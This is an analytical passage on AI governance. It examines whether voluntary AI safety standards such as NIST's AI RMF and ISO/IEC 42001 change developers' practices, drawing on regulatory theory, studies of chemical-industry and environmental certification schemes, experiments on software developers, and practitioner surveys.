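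Developers may also follow a guideline to reduce their legal liability and insurance premiums. If someone sues a developer after criminals get around its safeguards, the court may use a published guideline to decide what a careful developer would have done. Cihon lists protection from liability and lower insurance premiums among companies' reasons for adopting standards, and some US states have written a similar protection into their AI laws. The value of this protection depends on how likely a lawsuit is. If a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $50 million in court, its expected loss is $1 million a year. Halving that chance by following the guideline would save an average of $500,000 a year, which would not pay for $2 million of testing. The guideline must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether the developer followed it. If liability and insurance are influencing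 developers, we would expect insurers to ask about outside testing before they quote a price, and more developers to adopt such testing after a court relies on the guideline.

Finally, developers may follow a guideline to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Potoski and Prakash cite the George W. Bush administration, which set up voluntary climate programmes in place of mandatory rules. Developers have this motive only while a law seems likely and legislators seem willing to accept a voluntary substitute. Adoption should therefore rise as a bill advances and fall if the bill fails.

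Timing alone can't prove that a company followed a standard in order to prevent regulation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that many papers indicate companies change their behaviour when they expect regulation, but some of those companies may just be preparing to comply. A company preparing to comply has reason to do the expensive work in private as well, whereas one that hopes to prevent the law has most reason to do what legislators can see.

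### Clubs and free riders

If voluntary testing persuades Congress not to pass a law, every developer benefits, including those that did no testing. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Potoski and Prakash think a voluntary scheme can reduce this problem if, like a club, it gives members benefits that nonmembers don't get.

A club good is something that many people can use at once but that its owner can deny to those who don't pay, such as a toll road. In a voluntary scheme, the club good is the reputation that comes with membership. Members earn it mainly by meeting the scheme's obligations, and companies outside the scheme can't use its label. In seeking a good reputation, members also produce something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air or, in this case, better safeguards.

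The scheme's sponsor has to decide how much to demand. Strict obligations make the label more meaningful but deter many companies, while lax ones attract members who barely change what they do. If every company holds the label, buyers can't use it to find the most careful ones. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, examines the same tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, so government sponsorship does not remove it.

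Companies can also free ride inside the club by joining and using the label without doing the work. Poor performers have the most to gain from a reputation they haven't earned. If enough of them join, buyers stop trusting the label, and honest members keep paying for something that no longer brings them customers. Potoski and Prakash describe three defences, which they call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions.

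Companies also need to trust the sponsor not to quietly weaken the rules once the label is well known, or tighten them once members have invested too much to leave. Potoski and Prakash note that ISO can change a standard only with the approval of two-thirds of the members that helped to develop it and three-quarters of all voting members. NIST can't offer the same assurance about the AI RMF, because it decides the wording itself and takes instructions from the White House.

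### Why audits and rewards are both needed

The effect of audits and rewards is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a scheme certifies that developers have had outside experts attack their safeguards. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

A developer that stays out of the scheme has no costs or gains. Joining brings in 1 from extra sales, whether or not the developer complies. Falsely claiming to comply costs 0.2 in paperwork, while doing the testing costs 2, including the paperwork. If an audit exposes a false claim, the developer loses 5.

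With a 10 per cent chance of an audit, the expected results are:

False claim: 1 − 0.2 − (0.10 × 5) = 0.3

Real compliance: 1 − 2 = −1

The false claim pays best. If the scheme raises the chance of an audit to 60 per cent, the false claim yields 1 − 0.2 − (0.60 × 5) = −2.2. Real compliance still yields −1, so the developer leaves the scheme and gets 0. Real compliance wins only when the benefit also rises, for example to 2.5:

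| Market benefit | Audit chance | False claim | Real compliance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −1 | Claim falsely |
| 1 | 60% | −2.2 | −1 | Stay out |
| 2.5 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.5 | Claim falsely |
| 2.5 | 60% | −0.7 | 0.5 | Comply |

In general, if B is the benefit and p is the chance of an audit, a false claim yields B − 0.2 − 5p and real compliance yields B − 2. Real compliance is better than a false claim when 5p is greater than 1.8, so the chance of an audit must be above 36 per cent. B does not affect this comparison because honest and dishonest members both receive it, but real compliance is better than staying out only if B is greater than 2.

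Audits therefore determine whether members do the testing, and the reward determines whether honest developers join. Increasing the reward without adding audits raises the value of a false claim from 0.3 to 1.8. If only the audits increase, dishonest members leave but no honest developers join. A heavier penalty can make up for infrequent audits, though it would have to exceed 18 if the chance of an audit were 10 per cent.

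Among other simplifications, the model assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim. If auditors miss half of them, a 60 per cent chance of an audit means only a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, and a false claim with a benefit of 2.5 yields 0.8, again more than 0.5. This is a realistic worry. Two participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of practitioners' views, described financial pressure on auditors to sign off, and five were concerned that fines were ineffective or too low.

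Potoski and Prakash point out that customers and investors sometimes punish companies that don't join a scheme without rewarding those that do. If that makes the developer's payoff from staying out −1.5, real compliance is the least bad choice, at −1, even with a benefit of 1 and a 60 per cent audit chance. The benefit isn't fixed either, since it depends on how many other members cheat and whether buyers find out.

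The calculation leaves out harm to the public, so the developer's best choice is the same whether a failed safeguard would cost outsiders $5 million or $5 billion. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what real compliance is, and that the developer's managers know whether they have chosen it.

### Compliance without change

Sociologists have given reasons to doubt that managers always know whether their staff follow formal rules. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because society regards them as proper. A school with the approved structure keeps its funding and the public's confidence, whether or not the structure helps anyone learn. But general rules often suit particular cases badly, so following them closely would disrupt the work. The organisation therefore keeps the formal structure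 but lets staff work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspections become ceremonial because serious ones would expose the gap, and people inside and outside the organisation assume in good faith that the structure works.

A developer can therefore fail to follow the guideline without anyone lying. It might appoint a head of outside testing and write a good procedure, while a product team with a deadline gives the outside experts two days and an old version of the model. The company then truthfully reports that outside experts tested the safeguards. An auditor who asks for the procedure and the experts' contract gets both, so the company never incurs the penalty of 5.

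Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output, and give research and development units as an example. Buyers can quickly tell whether a model writes working code, but can't easily tell whether it would help a terrorist. If Meyer and Rowan are right, developers would control the quality of their models' code much more closely than they follow their own safety procedures, and companies with similar committees and policies might test their models very differently.

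Edelman (2004), in *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity*, explains how employers' symbolic compliance can affect the law meant to govern them. American civil rights laws were broad and ambiguous, which left employers largely free to decide what compliance meant. Lawyers, personnel managers and consultants spread particular answers between companies. These answers became normal whether or not they reduced discrimination, and courts then drew on them when deciding what the law required.

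*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies this theory to companies' AI governance. Drawing on earlier work about privacy law, it describes how judges may first mention a company's internal structures, later treat them as relevant to whether the company complied, and finally defer to them. This could weaken the influence a standard has through the courts. If most developers give outside experts two days, a court that asks what careful developers do may conclude that two days is enough.

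If compliance is symbolic, companies should respond to a new law or guideline by creating more committees, job titles and documents, but without delaying or changing more releases. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as regulatory pressure grows, companies' visible governance expands without a proportionate increase in their control over AI systems. Researchers could test this hypothesis, but so far it shows only that the theory is coherent.

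Symbolic structures may also come to have real effects over time. Edelman accepts that law can indirectly produce significant change by altering people's ideas of good management. A company may appoint a head of outside testing for appearances, but that person may then hire people who take the work seriously and start objecting to releases. Potoski and Prakash similarly allow that a scheme founded to prevent regulation may turn into a serious effort to solve the problem.

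### Standards that suit established companies

Developers might fully follow a standard without changing anything, because they wrote it to describe what they already did. Standards committees expect members to give technical reasons for their proposals, but Cihon notes that such reasons can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners and losers.

Established companies can gain from a weak standard, which gives them a good reputation at no cost, or from an expensive one, which burdens smaller competitors more. If outside testing costs $2 million, it takes 0.02 per cent of annual revenue at a developer that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $20 million. Potoski and Prakash report that small firms are often wary of industry schemes for this reason.

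A standard that large companies support can still be good for the public. Cihon recounts how the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals once American rules restricted them, because it wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits. The ban was also in the public's interest.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the final standard with what the largest companies did before the committee met. If the standard requires nothing beyond what those companies were already doing, their full compliance is no evidence that it influenced them, though it may still have improved practice at smaller companies.

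### Cihon's case for AI standards and the frontier

Cihon wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when few people concerned about advanced AI paid much attention to standards. He argued that existing standards bodies, which have long experience getting experts to agree, could help govern AI internationally without governments having to create a new institution. If rival laboratories publicly committed to the same standard, each would learn something about the others' safety practices without anyone publishing dangerous research. World Trade Organization rules require member states to use suitable international standards in their product regulations, and multinational companies often find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere.

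He did not expect the market alone to get companies to adopt standards. In his view, adoption is harder to achieve the further a practice is from anything a customer buys. He thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community, and the trade rules would not help because they cover only products and closely related processes. He pointed out that ISO 14001 had spread around the world without solving the larger environmental problems.

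The small number of frontier AI developers helps voluntary standards work in some ways. The companies can watch each other fairly easily, and they share a reputation, since an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. Potoski and Prakash say that large chemical companies led the founding of their industry's Responsible Care programme because they had the most to lose from other firms' accidents. But a small group can also agree more easily on undemanding rules, and if all its members hold the same certificate, buyers can't use it to choose between them.

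Fast product cycles make compliance expensive. If a new model would bring in $1.2 billion a year, each month's delay postpones about $100 million in revenue. The rewards and penalties in the invented scheme would hardly matter to such a developer, and neither would a $1 million fine under California's SB 53. Cihon proposes handling rapid change by standardising the process, so that a company doesn't have to start again with each product, but procedures are also the easiest to decouple from actual practice.

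The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company that pays for a coding assistant gains little when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Potoski and Prakash observe that green products sell best when the buyer also gets something personally, such as the health benefits associated with organic food. Buyers may pay for AI that is reliable and keeps their data secure, but they are less likely to pay for protection against a catastrophe. Lawsuits could make developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders, though victims might struggle to prove which model was involved, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay.

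These theories give good reason to expect developers to adopt common technical protocols and standards that protect their customers. For catastrophic risks, they suggest that developers will often say they have adopted standards but change their practices much less than that implies, unless a government or a truly independent auditor imposes consequences for the gap.

Later writers have mostly developed Cihon's warnings. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which cites his report, finds broad agreement that standards matter for frontier safety but notes that people often don't specify which type they need. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary commitments depend on political continuity and may lead to symbolic compliance without enforceable standards or independent oversight.

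*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing companies that run AI models for customers and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Some of the measures it considers rely on companies attesting to what they have done, and these attestations mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them. This is consistent with Cihon's view that enforced standards need outside institutions.

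One of his complaints is now out of date. In 2019, the leading laboratories concerned about the risks of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assessed 16 companies and gave nearly all of them credit for working with industry peers and standards bodies. But taking part costs companies much less than delaying a release, and it gives them a say in how demanding the standards will be.

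## Studies with a comparison group

If the theories are right, many developers will say they follow a standard without changing much. To test this, researchers have to estimate what the developers would have done without the standard. Lane proposed a way to do this for AI standards in her January 2026 report for NIST. She found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it was descriptive. For emerging technologies such as AI, she thought there might be none. She attributed the lack of research to poor data about the results of public investment in science and to a habit of treating a standard's publication as the goal.

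Lane says nobody had applied her approach to standards before. She may be right about the whole process from drafting to results, but researchers had been comparing members and non-members of voluntary industry schemes since about 2000. A few have also run experiments on software developers.

### From inputs to goals

Lane divides the life of a standard into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. One of her examples is using AI to combine a patient's medical records from hospitals, laboratories and insurers. For a standard on how to report errors in this process, the inputs would include experts' time and existing research, the activities would be drafting and voting, and the output would be the published document. The main outcome would be adoption by the people who combine records, and the goal might be fewer misleading entries in patients' files. A standards body controls only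 the first three stages, so it can do them well and still have no effect on patients.

She recommends that evaluators start collecting data before the standard appears, so they know what practice was like beforehand. She also wants outsiders to carry out the evaluation. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, she said that people who simply ask for standards will get plenty, but that this doesn't mean anyone will adopt them.

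Lane is less careful in one part of the report, writing that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust". An evaluation is supposed to test whether they do.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Lane defines a standard's impact as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the standard, so they use a comparison group to estimate it.

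Take the guideline that advises developers to publish uncertainty intervals with their test scores, and suppose that researchers count how many companies do so before and after it appears. The numbers are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt the guideline | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Companies that don't | 15% | 40% | +25 points |
| Gap between the groups | 5 points | 10 points | +5 points |

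The adopters gained 30 points, but the other companies gained 25 without adopting the guideline, so the best estimate of its effect is 30 − 25 = 5 points. Economists call this method difference in differences. Looking only at the adopters would put the effect at 30 points, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would put it at 10, because the adopters were already 5 points ahead.

A study with a comparison group can also show a larger effect than a before-and-after study. If publication of intervals had fallen by 10 points among the other companies, perhaps because competition had made everyone more secretive, the same 30-point gain among adopters would imply an effect of 40 points.

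The method assumes that the adopters would also have gained 25 points without the guideline. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but they can't prove that the parallel trend would have continued. If the adopters had recently hired statisticians, they might have gained all 30 points anyway, in which case the guideline had no effect.

The comparison companies may also have used the guideline without announcing it. If the guideline caused 10 points of their 25-point change, only 15 points would have happened anyway, and its effect on the adopters was 15 points rather than 5.

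When the effect is small, the choice of scale can affect which group appears to have improved more. The share of companies publishing intervals rose to 2.5 times its original level among adopters of the guideline and to about 2.7 times among the others, so in relative terms the companies that did not adopt it improved slightly more.

The 5-point estimate could also be due to chance. If there are 100 companies in each group and none of them abandons the practice, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 6.3 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to 17 points. The researchers would need about 600 companies in each group to distinguish an estimate of 5 points from zero, and there are nowhere near that many frontier AI developers.

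Lane discusses several other ways an evaluation of AI standards could go wrong. Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their results (self-selection). A company may also adopt several standards at once. If it starts using NIST's testing guidance in the year it earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and writes a safety framework for California, researchers will struggle to tell which of the three changed its tests.

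The measure may be poor. A standard might aim to reduce systematic errors, but these can come from the statistics, the people who use the system or the institution around it. An error in a hiring tool is also very different from one in farm machinery. A result from one industry may not hold in another. Lane accepts that a full evaluation will sometimes be impossible because there are too few cases or too many other influences.

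### Experiments on software developers

Random assignment, as in the trials that measure uplift, prevents self-selection. Randomized experiments are rare in research on AI practice, including among the 161 studies reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*.

The best example comes from software engineering more generally. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, says its code of ethics is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked each participant to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on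 strong ethical standards, and the rest that it rested on the ACM code. They showed the second group a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, most of which came from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 41 of 49 chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not seen it, or 84 per cent of each group. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when the cars detected an official test. Of those who had seen the code, 21 of 49 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

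McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for either students or professionals. They tracked whether the students opened the code or stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds, and excluding the two who did neither did not change the result.

This is fairly good evidence that showing developers a list of principles doesn't greatly change their decisions, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the margin of error on a single dilemma is up to 19 percentage points either way. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that message. Participants also knew that nobody would reward or punish them for their answers.

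A code of ethics also differs from NIST's testing guidance. Most engineers know they shouldn't cheat on an emissions test, but many may not know how to calculate the standard error of a benchmark score. A technical guideline could change their work by teaching them a method, even if a code of ethics doesn't change their values.

McNamara and colleagues came across a possible alternative. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case from the news was willing to write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students were. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to learn about the case, so those who recognised it may have been more conscientious to begin with.

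Another experiment concerned model cards, which are short documents that describe what an AI model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and its limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Only about 43 per cent had model cards, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Good documentation might attract users, or developers of popular models might take more trouble over documentation.

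A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. Liang and colleagues compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared with those of 92 similar models that didn't get new cards.

The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 48 per cent), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the comparison models.

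Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But the three weeks after the later batch also included Thanksgiving, so this explanation isn't very convincing. The samples were small, and the researchers don't say they randomly chose which models would get a card. They call for larger randomised studies.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about standards because it measured what users did after a Hugging Face employee wrote the cards. The developers didn't have to change anything. If the 29 per cent increase is real, it suggests that developers could gain users by documenting their models, which would give them a commercial reason to do so, but it does not show that a documentation standard would make them start.

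Other research on model cards lacks a comparison of this kind. To analyze documentation quality, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) deliberately sampled mostly models whose developers had adopted the idea of model cards. Such a sample can show how well adopters fill in their cards, but not how they would have documented their models if the format didn't exist.

Liang and colleagues found a sign that tools may change what developers do when advice does not. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and about 85 per cent of those sections appeared to come from software that built the model and filled in part of the card automatically. The study had no comparison group, but few of these developers would probably have written the section by hand. A standards agency might change more behaviour by getting its method built into popular testing software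 than by persuading engineers to read a guideline.

### Responsible Care

Researchers have to look to other industries for evidence on what whole companies do. They have most closely studied Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply after several accidents, above all the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

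Responsible Care resembled NIST's AI RMF in important ways. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. Every member of the association had to take part, but companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They could do so because federal law required both members and non-members to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

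Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could have looked very successful in a before-and-after comparison. In King and Lenox's simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but they found no sign that it improved members' performance.

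Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox call this adverse selection, meaning that poor performers join a scheme to benefit from its reputation. They also discuss moral hazard, in which members neglect the work because nobody checks it. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both as general challenges for such schemes. The evidence for adverse selection is stronger here, because companies that joined after 1990 did not significantly change their performance when they joined.

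After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, the comparison group also benefited, and the study would understate how much the programme helped.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's methods left the question open. King and Lenox's more careful analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period and on production figures that some plants reported inconsistently. In a working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for self-selection with a different method.

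They looked for something that would push a company to join Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local political pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This makes joining cheaper for Dow, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and once Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana is a member too. Pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is probably the cause.

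Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such improvement on average. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to its size, by 7 to 9 per cent. The average plant was reducing this figure by about 6 per cent a year, so joining would have cancelled out roughly a year of reductions.

The unadjusted figures suggest the opposite. Between 1990 and 2000, this measure of pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year among participants and by 2.6 per cent among non-participants. The two groups differed in many ways besides membership, so the adjusted result is more credible, but it depends heavily on the correction. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to cut its pollution in Louisiana, the method would give a misleading result. The researchers ran statistical checks for this problem, but these can't rule it out.

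The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which reported that Responsible Care had reduced accidents at members' plants. This is plausible because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A study of AI standards could similarly find that developers had become better at preventing outages or data leaks but no better at preventing harm to third parties.

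### Certified management systems

Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, have been more encouraging. Like Responsible Care, it doesn't limit pollution, but outside auditors check companies before certifying them. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without joining. Their analysis accounted for each facility's earlier compliance and for the possibility that compliance affected the decision to join.

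In *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. The "weak sword" is ISO 14001's fairly mild system of monitoring and sanctions. If that is enough to improve behaviour, a voluntary scheme may not need severe penalties.

These results depend on how well the researchers dealt with self-selection. A company that has already decided to install cleaner equipment may seek a certificate to advertise the fact, and its emissions would have fallen without ISO 14001. All the facilities were also subject to a binding law, so the studies measured what certification added to regulation, not whether certification could replace it. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?* describes continuing doubts among other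 researchers about whether such systems help companies regulate themselves.

Levine and Toffel studied the quality standard ISO 9001 in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). They matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in total. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and among the survivors, their sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

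The results suggest that certification is compatible with a healthy business, but they don't show that certified companies made better products, which is the purpose of a quality standard. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can see. For example, a company that expects to win a large contract may get certified because the customer requires it, and then grow because of the contract.

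Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI, but most of the evidence on its schemes doesn't address whether they change what organisations do. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has basic protections such as firewalls and up-to-date software. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such and colleagues, 2019) tested these protections against attacks that used widely available tools and found that they worked well. This shows that the protections are worth having, but not that certification causes companies to adopt them.

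The British government also cites insurance data in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92 per cent fewer claims. Some of this difference may be due to the scheme, but organisations that get certified probably took more care over security beforehand. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often the same organisations made claims before they were certified, and how claims changed among similar organisations that were never certified.

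NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework is even harder to evaluate, because NIST doesn't certify the organisations that use it and each one decides how much of it to apply. Researchers therefore can't easily establish who adopted it or when, and they would have the same difficulty with the AI RMF.

### Why some schemes may have worked better

The most obvious difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 is that members of Responsible Care could write their own reports, whereas ISO 14001 used outside auditors who could refuse to issue a certificate. King and Lenox reached a similar view by comparing Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants that an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of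 these cases.

King and Lenox conclude that a scheme may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties. An association of competitors may be unwilling to punish its members, and antitrust law limits its power to do so. But an independent body without good information can't tell which members deserve punishment. The nuclear scheme had both independence and information because a regulator backed it.

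This explanation fits the theory that voluntary schemes need audits and sanctions, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about each scheme. Nuclear companies may have behaved well because there were fewer of them than in the chemical industry, and because regulation had reduced competition between them. The studies of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care also covered different companies and used different methods, and three schemes are too few to isolate the effect of audits.

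A better test would compare companies within the same industry. Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002, and both pollution studies covered only earlier years. Comparing members' progress before and after the association introduced outside checks, with non-members as the comparison group, would come closer to showing what those checks achieved.

Comparisons between industries are also difficult because some industries are more likely than others to have codes of conduct. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Researchers who compared these industries with others might conclude that the codes made companies more dangerous, when the danger had led to the codes.

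### How far the evidence applies to AI

The AI RMF has no outside checks or penalties, and neither did Responsible Care in the years these studies covered. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to ISO 14001 because both involve outside auditors. On this evidence, an AI company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is more likely to have changed its procedures than one that only says it follows the AI RMF. This is only a reasonable guess, since no study here measured either document's effect on AI developers.

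Certification may achieve less in AI than in manufacturing. A chemical plant produces similar goods for years, so an auditor can examine the same equipment on each visit, but an AI developer may replace its main product between audits. Harm from AI is also harder to measure. A factory can measure its emissions in kilograms, while two testers may disagree about how much a model would help someone build a weapon. If auditors can't measure the harm, they are more likely to judge a company by its paperwork.

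The pollution studies also depended on emissions data that companies had to report whether or not they joined a scheme. There is no similar record of harm from AI models or of how often developers delay a release because of a test result. Requiring all large developers to report a few such facts in the same form would help researchers evaluate every later standard, including those the developers did not adopt.

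Evaluations may also take too long. Lane notes that agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to yield benefits, though she thinks rapid competition in AI could produce useful results sooner. An evaluation that followed AI companies for a decade, as King and Lenox followed chemical plants, would mostly describe models no longer in use. Researchers could instead measure early steps, such as whether developers publish uncertainty intervals, and use other evidence to judge whether those steps reduce harm.

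NIST could run an experiment with smaller companies. It can't stop half of them from reading a public document, but it could choose at random which ones to help. Suppose it offers 400 of 800 companies free help with the guideline on uncertainty intervals. In this invented case, 60 per cent of the companies offered help adopt the guideline, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A year later, 45 per cent of the companies offered help publish intervals, compared with 37 per cent of the others.

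The offer therefore raised the share of companies that publish intervals by 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points. But it persuaded only 40 per cent of the companies to adopt the guideline, because some would have done so anyway and others never did. If the offer worked only by persuading companies to adopt, the effect on those it persuaded was 8 / 0.4 = 20 points. This estimate would be too high if the assistance taught companies things that weren't in the guideline. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used similar reasoning, except that they had to find an outside influence on membership, while NIST could create one.

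There are too few frontier developers to compare one group of them with another, but a willing developer could run an experiment internally. It could randomly assign half of its evaluation teams to use NIST's reporting template and have outsiders grade all the teams' reports without knowing which teams had used it. This would show whether the template improved the reports at that company, but not whether better reports led managers to delay a dangerous release, because a single company makes too few release decisions to compare.

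## What surveys and interviews with practitioners show

Researchers can ask people who work with AI what they do and why when experiments aren't practical. Surveys can show how many organisations know about NIST's AI RMF, and interviews can reveal reasons and obstacles that an outsider would miss. These methods rely on people describing their own conduct accurately, and they can't establish that a guideline caused a change.

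### How many organisations say a standard influences them

Some of the most direct recent figures come from a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. They asked business leaders in several regions and many industries, though not in China, about responsible AI, the industry's usual term for work to make AI systems safe, fair and reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of organisations that named each of these influences on their decisions:

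| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not an option | 36% |
| NIST's AI RMF | Not an option | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 17% | 12% |

A company that names a standard as an influence has not necessarily adopted it. One company might name the AI RMF because its engineers work through the framework, and another because a customer once mentioned it in a questionnaire. Some people also seem to have answered loosely, judging by the row on executive orders. Slightly more organisations named an executive order in 2025 than in 2024, even though Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025. Some of them may have been thinking of one of Trump's orders.

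Respondents could name several influences, so the 36 and 33 per cent who named each document may overlap. The share that named at least one could be anywhere from 36 to 69 per cent. Neither document was an option in 2024, so there is no trend to report.

Stanford HAI presents these results without a sample size, a response rate or the exact question, and does not separate companies that build AI from those that only use it. A bank that buys a chatbot counts the same as a company that trains a frontier model, and there are far more companies like the bank. Readers can therefore learn very little about frontier developers from these figures.

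The response rate matters because companies that take governance seriously are probably more willing to answer questions about it. For example, researchers might write to 1,000 companies, 200 of which use the AI RMF, and receive replies from 66 users and 134 non-users. They would then find that 33 per cent of respondents use the framework, although the true share is 20 per cent.

The survey also suggests that awareness of a risk often doesn't lead to action. In 2025, 44 per cent of respondents considered unintended or autonomous actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29 per cent said their organisation was actively mitigating it. For fairness, the figures were 30 and 22 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) described a similar gap in an earlier McKinsey survey. Since organisations have little reason to understate their efforts, the real gap may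 be wider.

Leaders' opinions about what works are less reliable. A quarter of respondents credited their responsible AI policies with reducing the number of incidents, up from 17 per cent in 2024. But the share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 per cent in both years, and among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Both sets of answers could be true, because the policies may have prevented incidents that would otherwise have happened. But leaders who credit the policies are estimating how many incidents they would have had without them, usually with no comparison group.

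McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses respondents' answers to give organisations a maturity score with four levels. At level 2 an organisation is still integrating its responsible AI practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. This may reflect real progress, but a company could also score higher because its managers had learned which answers sound good, or lower because they had learned enough to notice what it lacked.

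### The claim about the Fortune 500

In the AI Index survey, 33 per cent of organisations across several regions said the AI RMF had influenced them. The survey didn't ask about adoption, and it doesn't support the frequently repeated claim that 40 to 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, have adopted the framework. Very large companies may well be above the survey average, but the published results don't show this.

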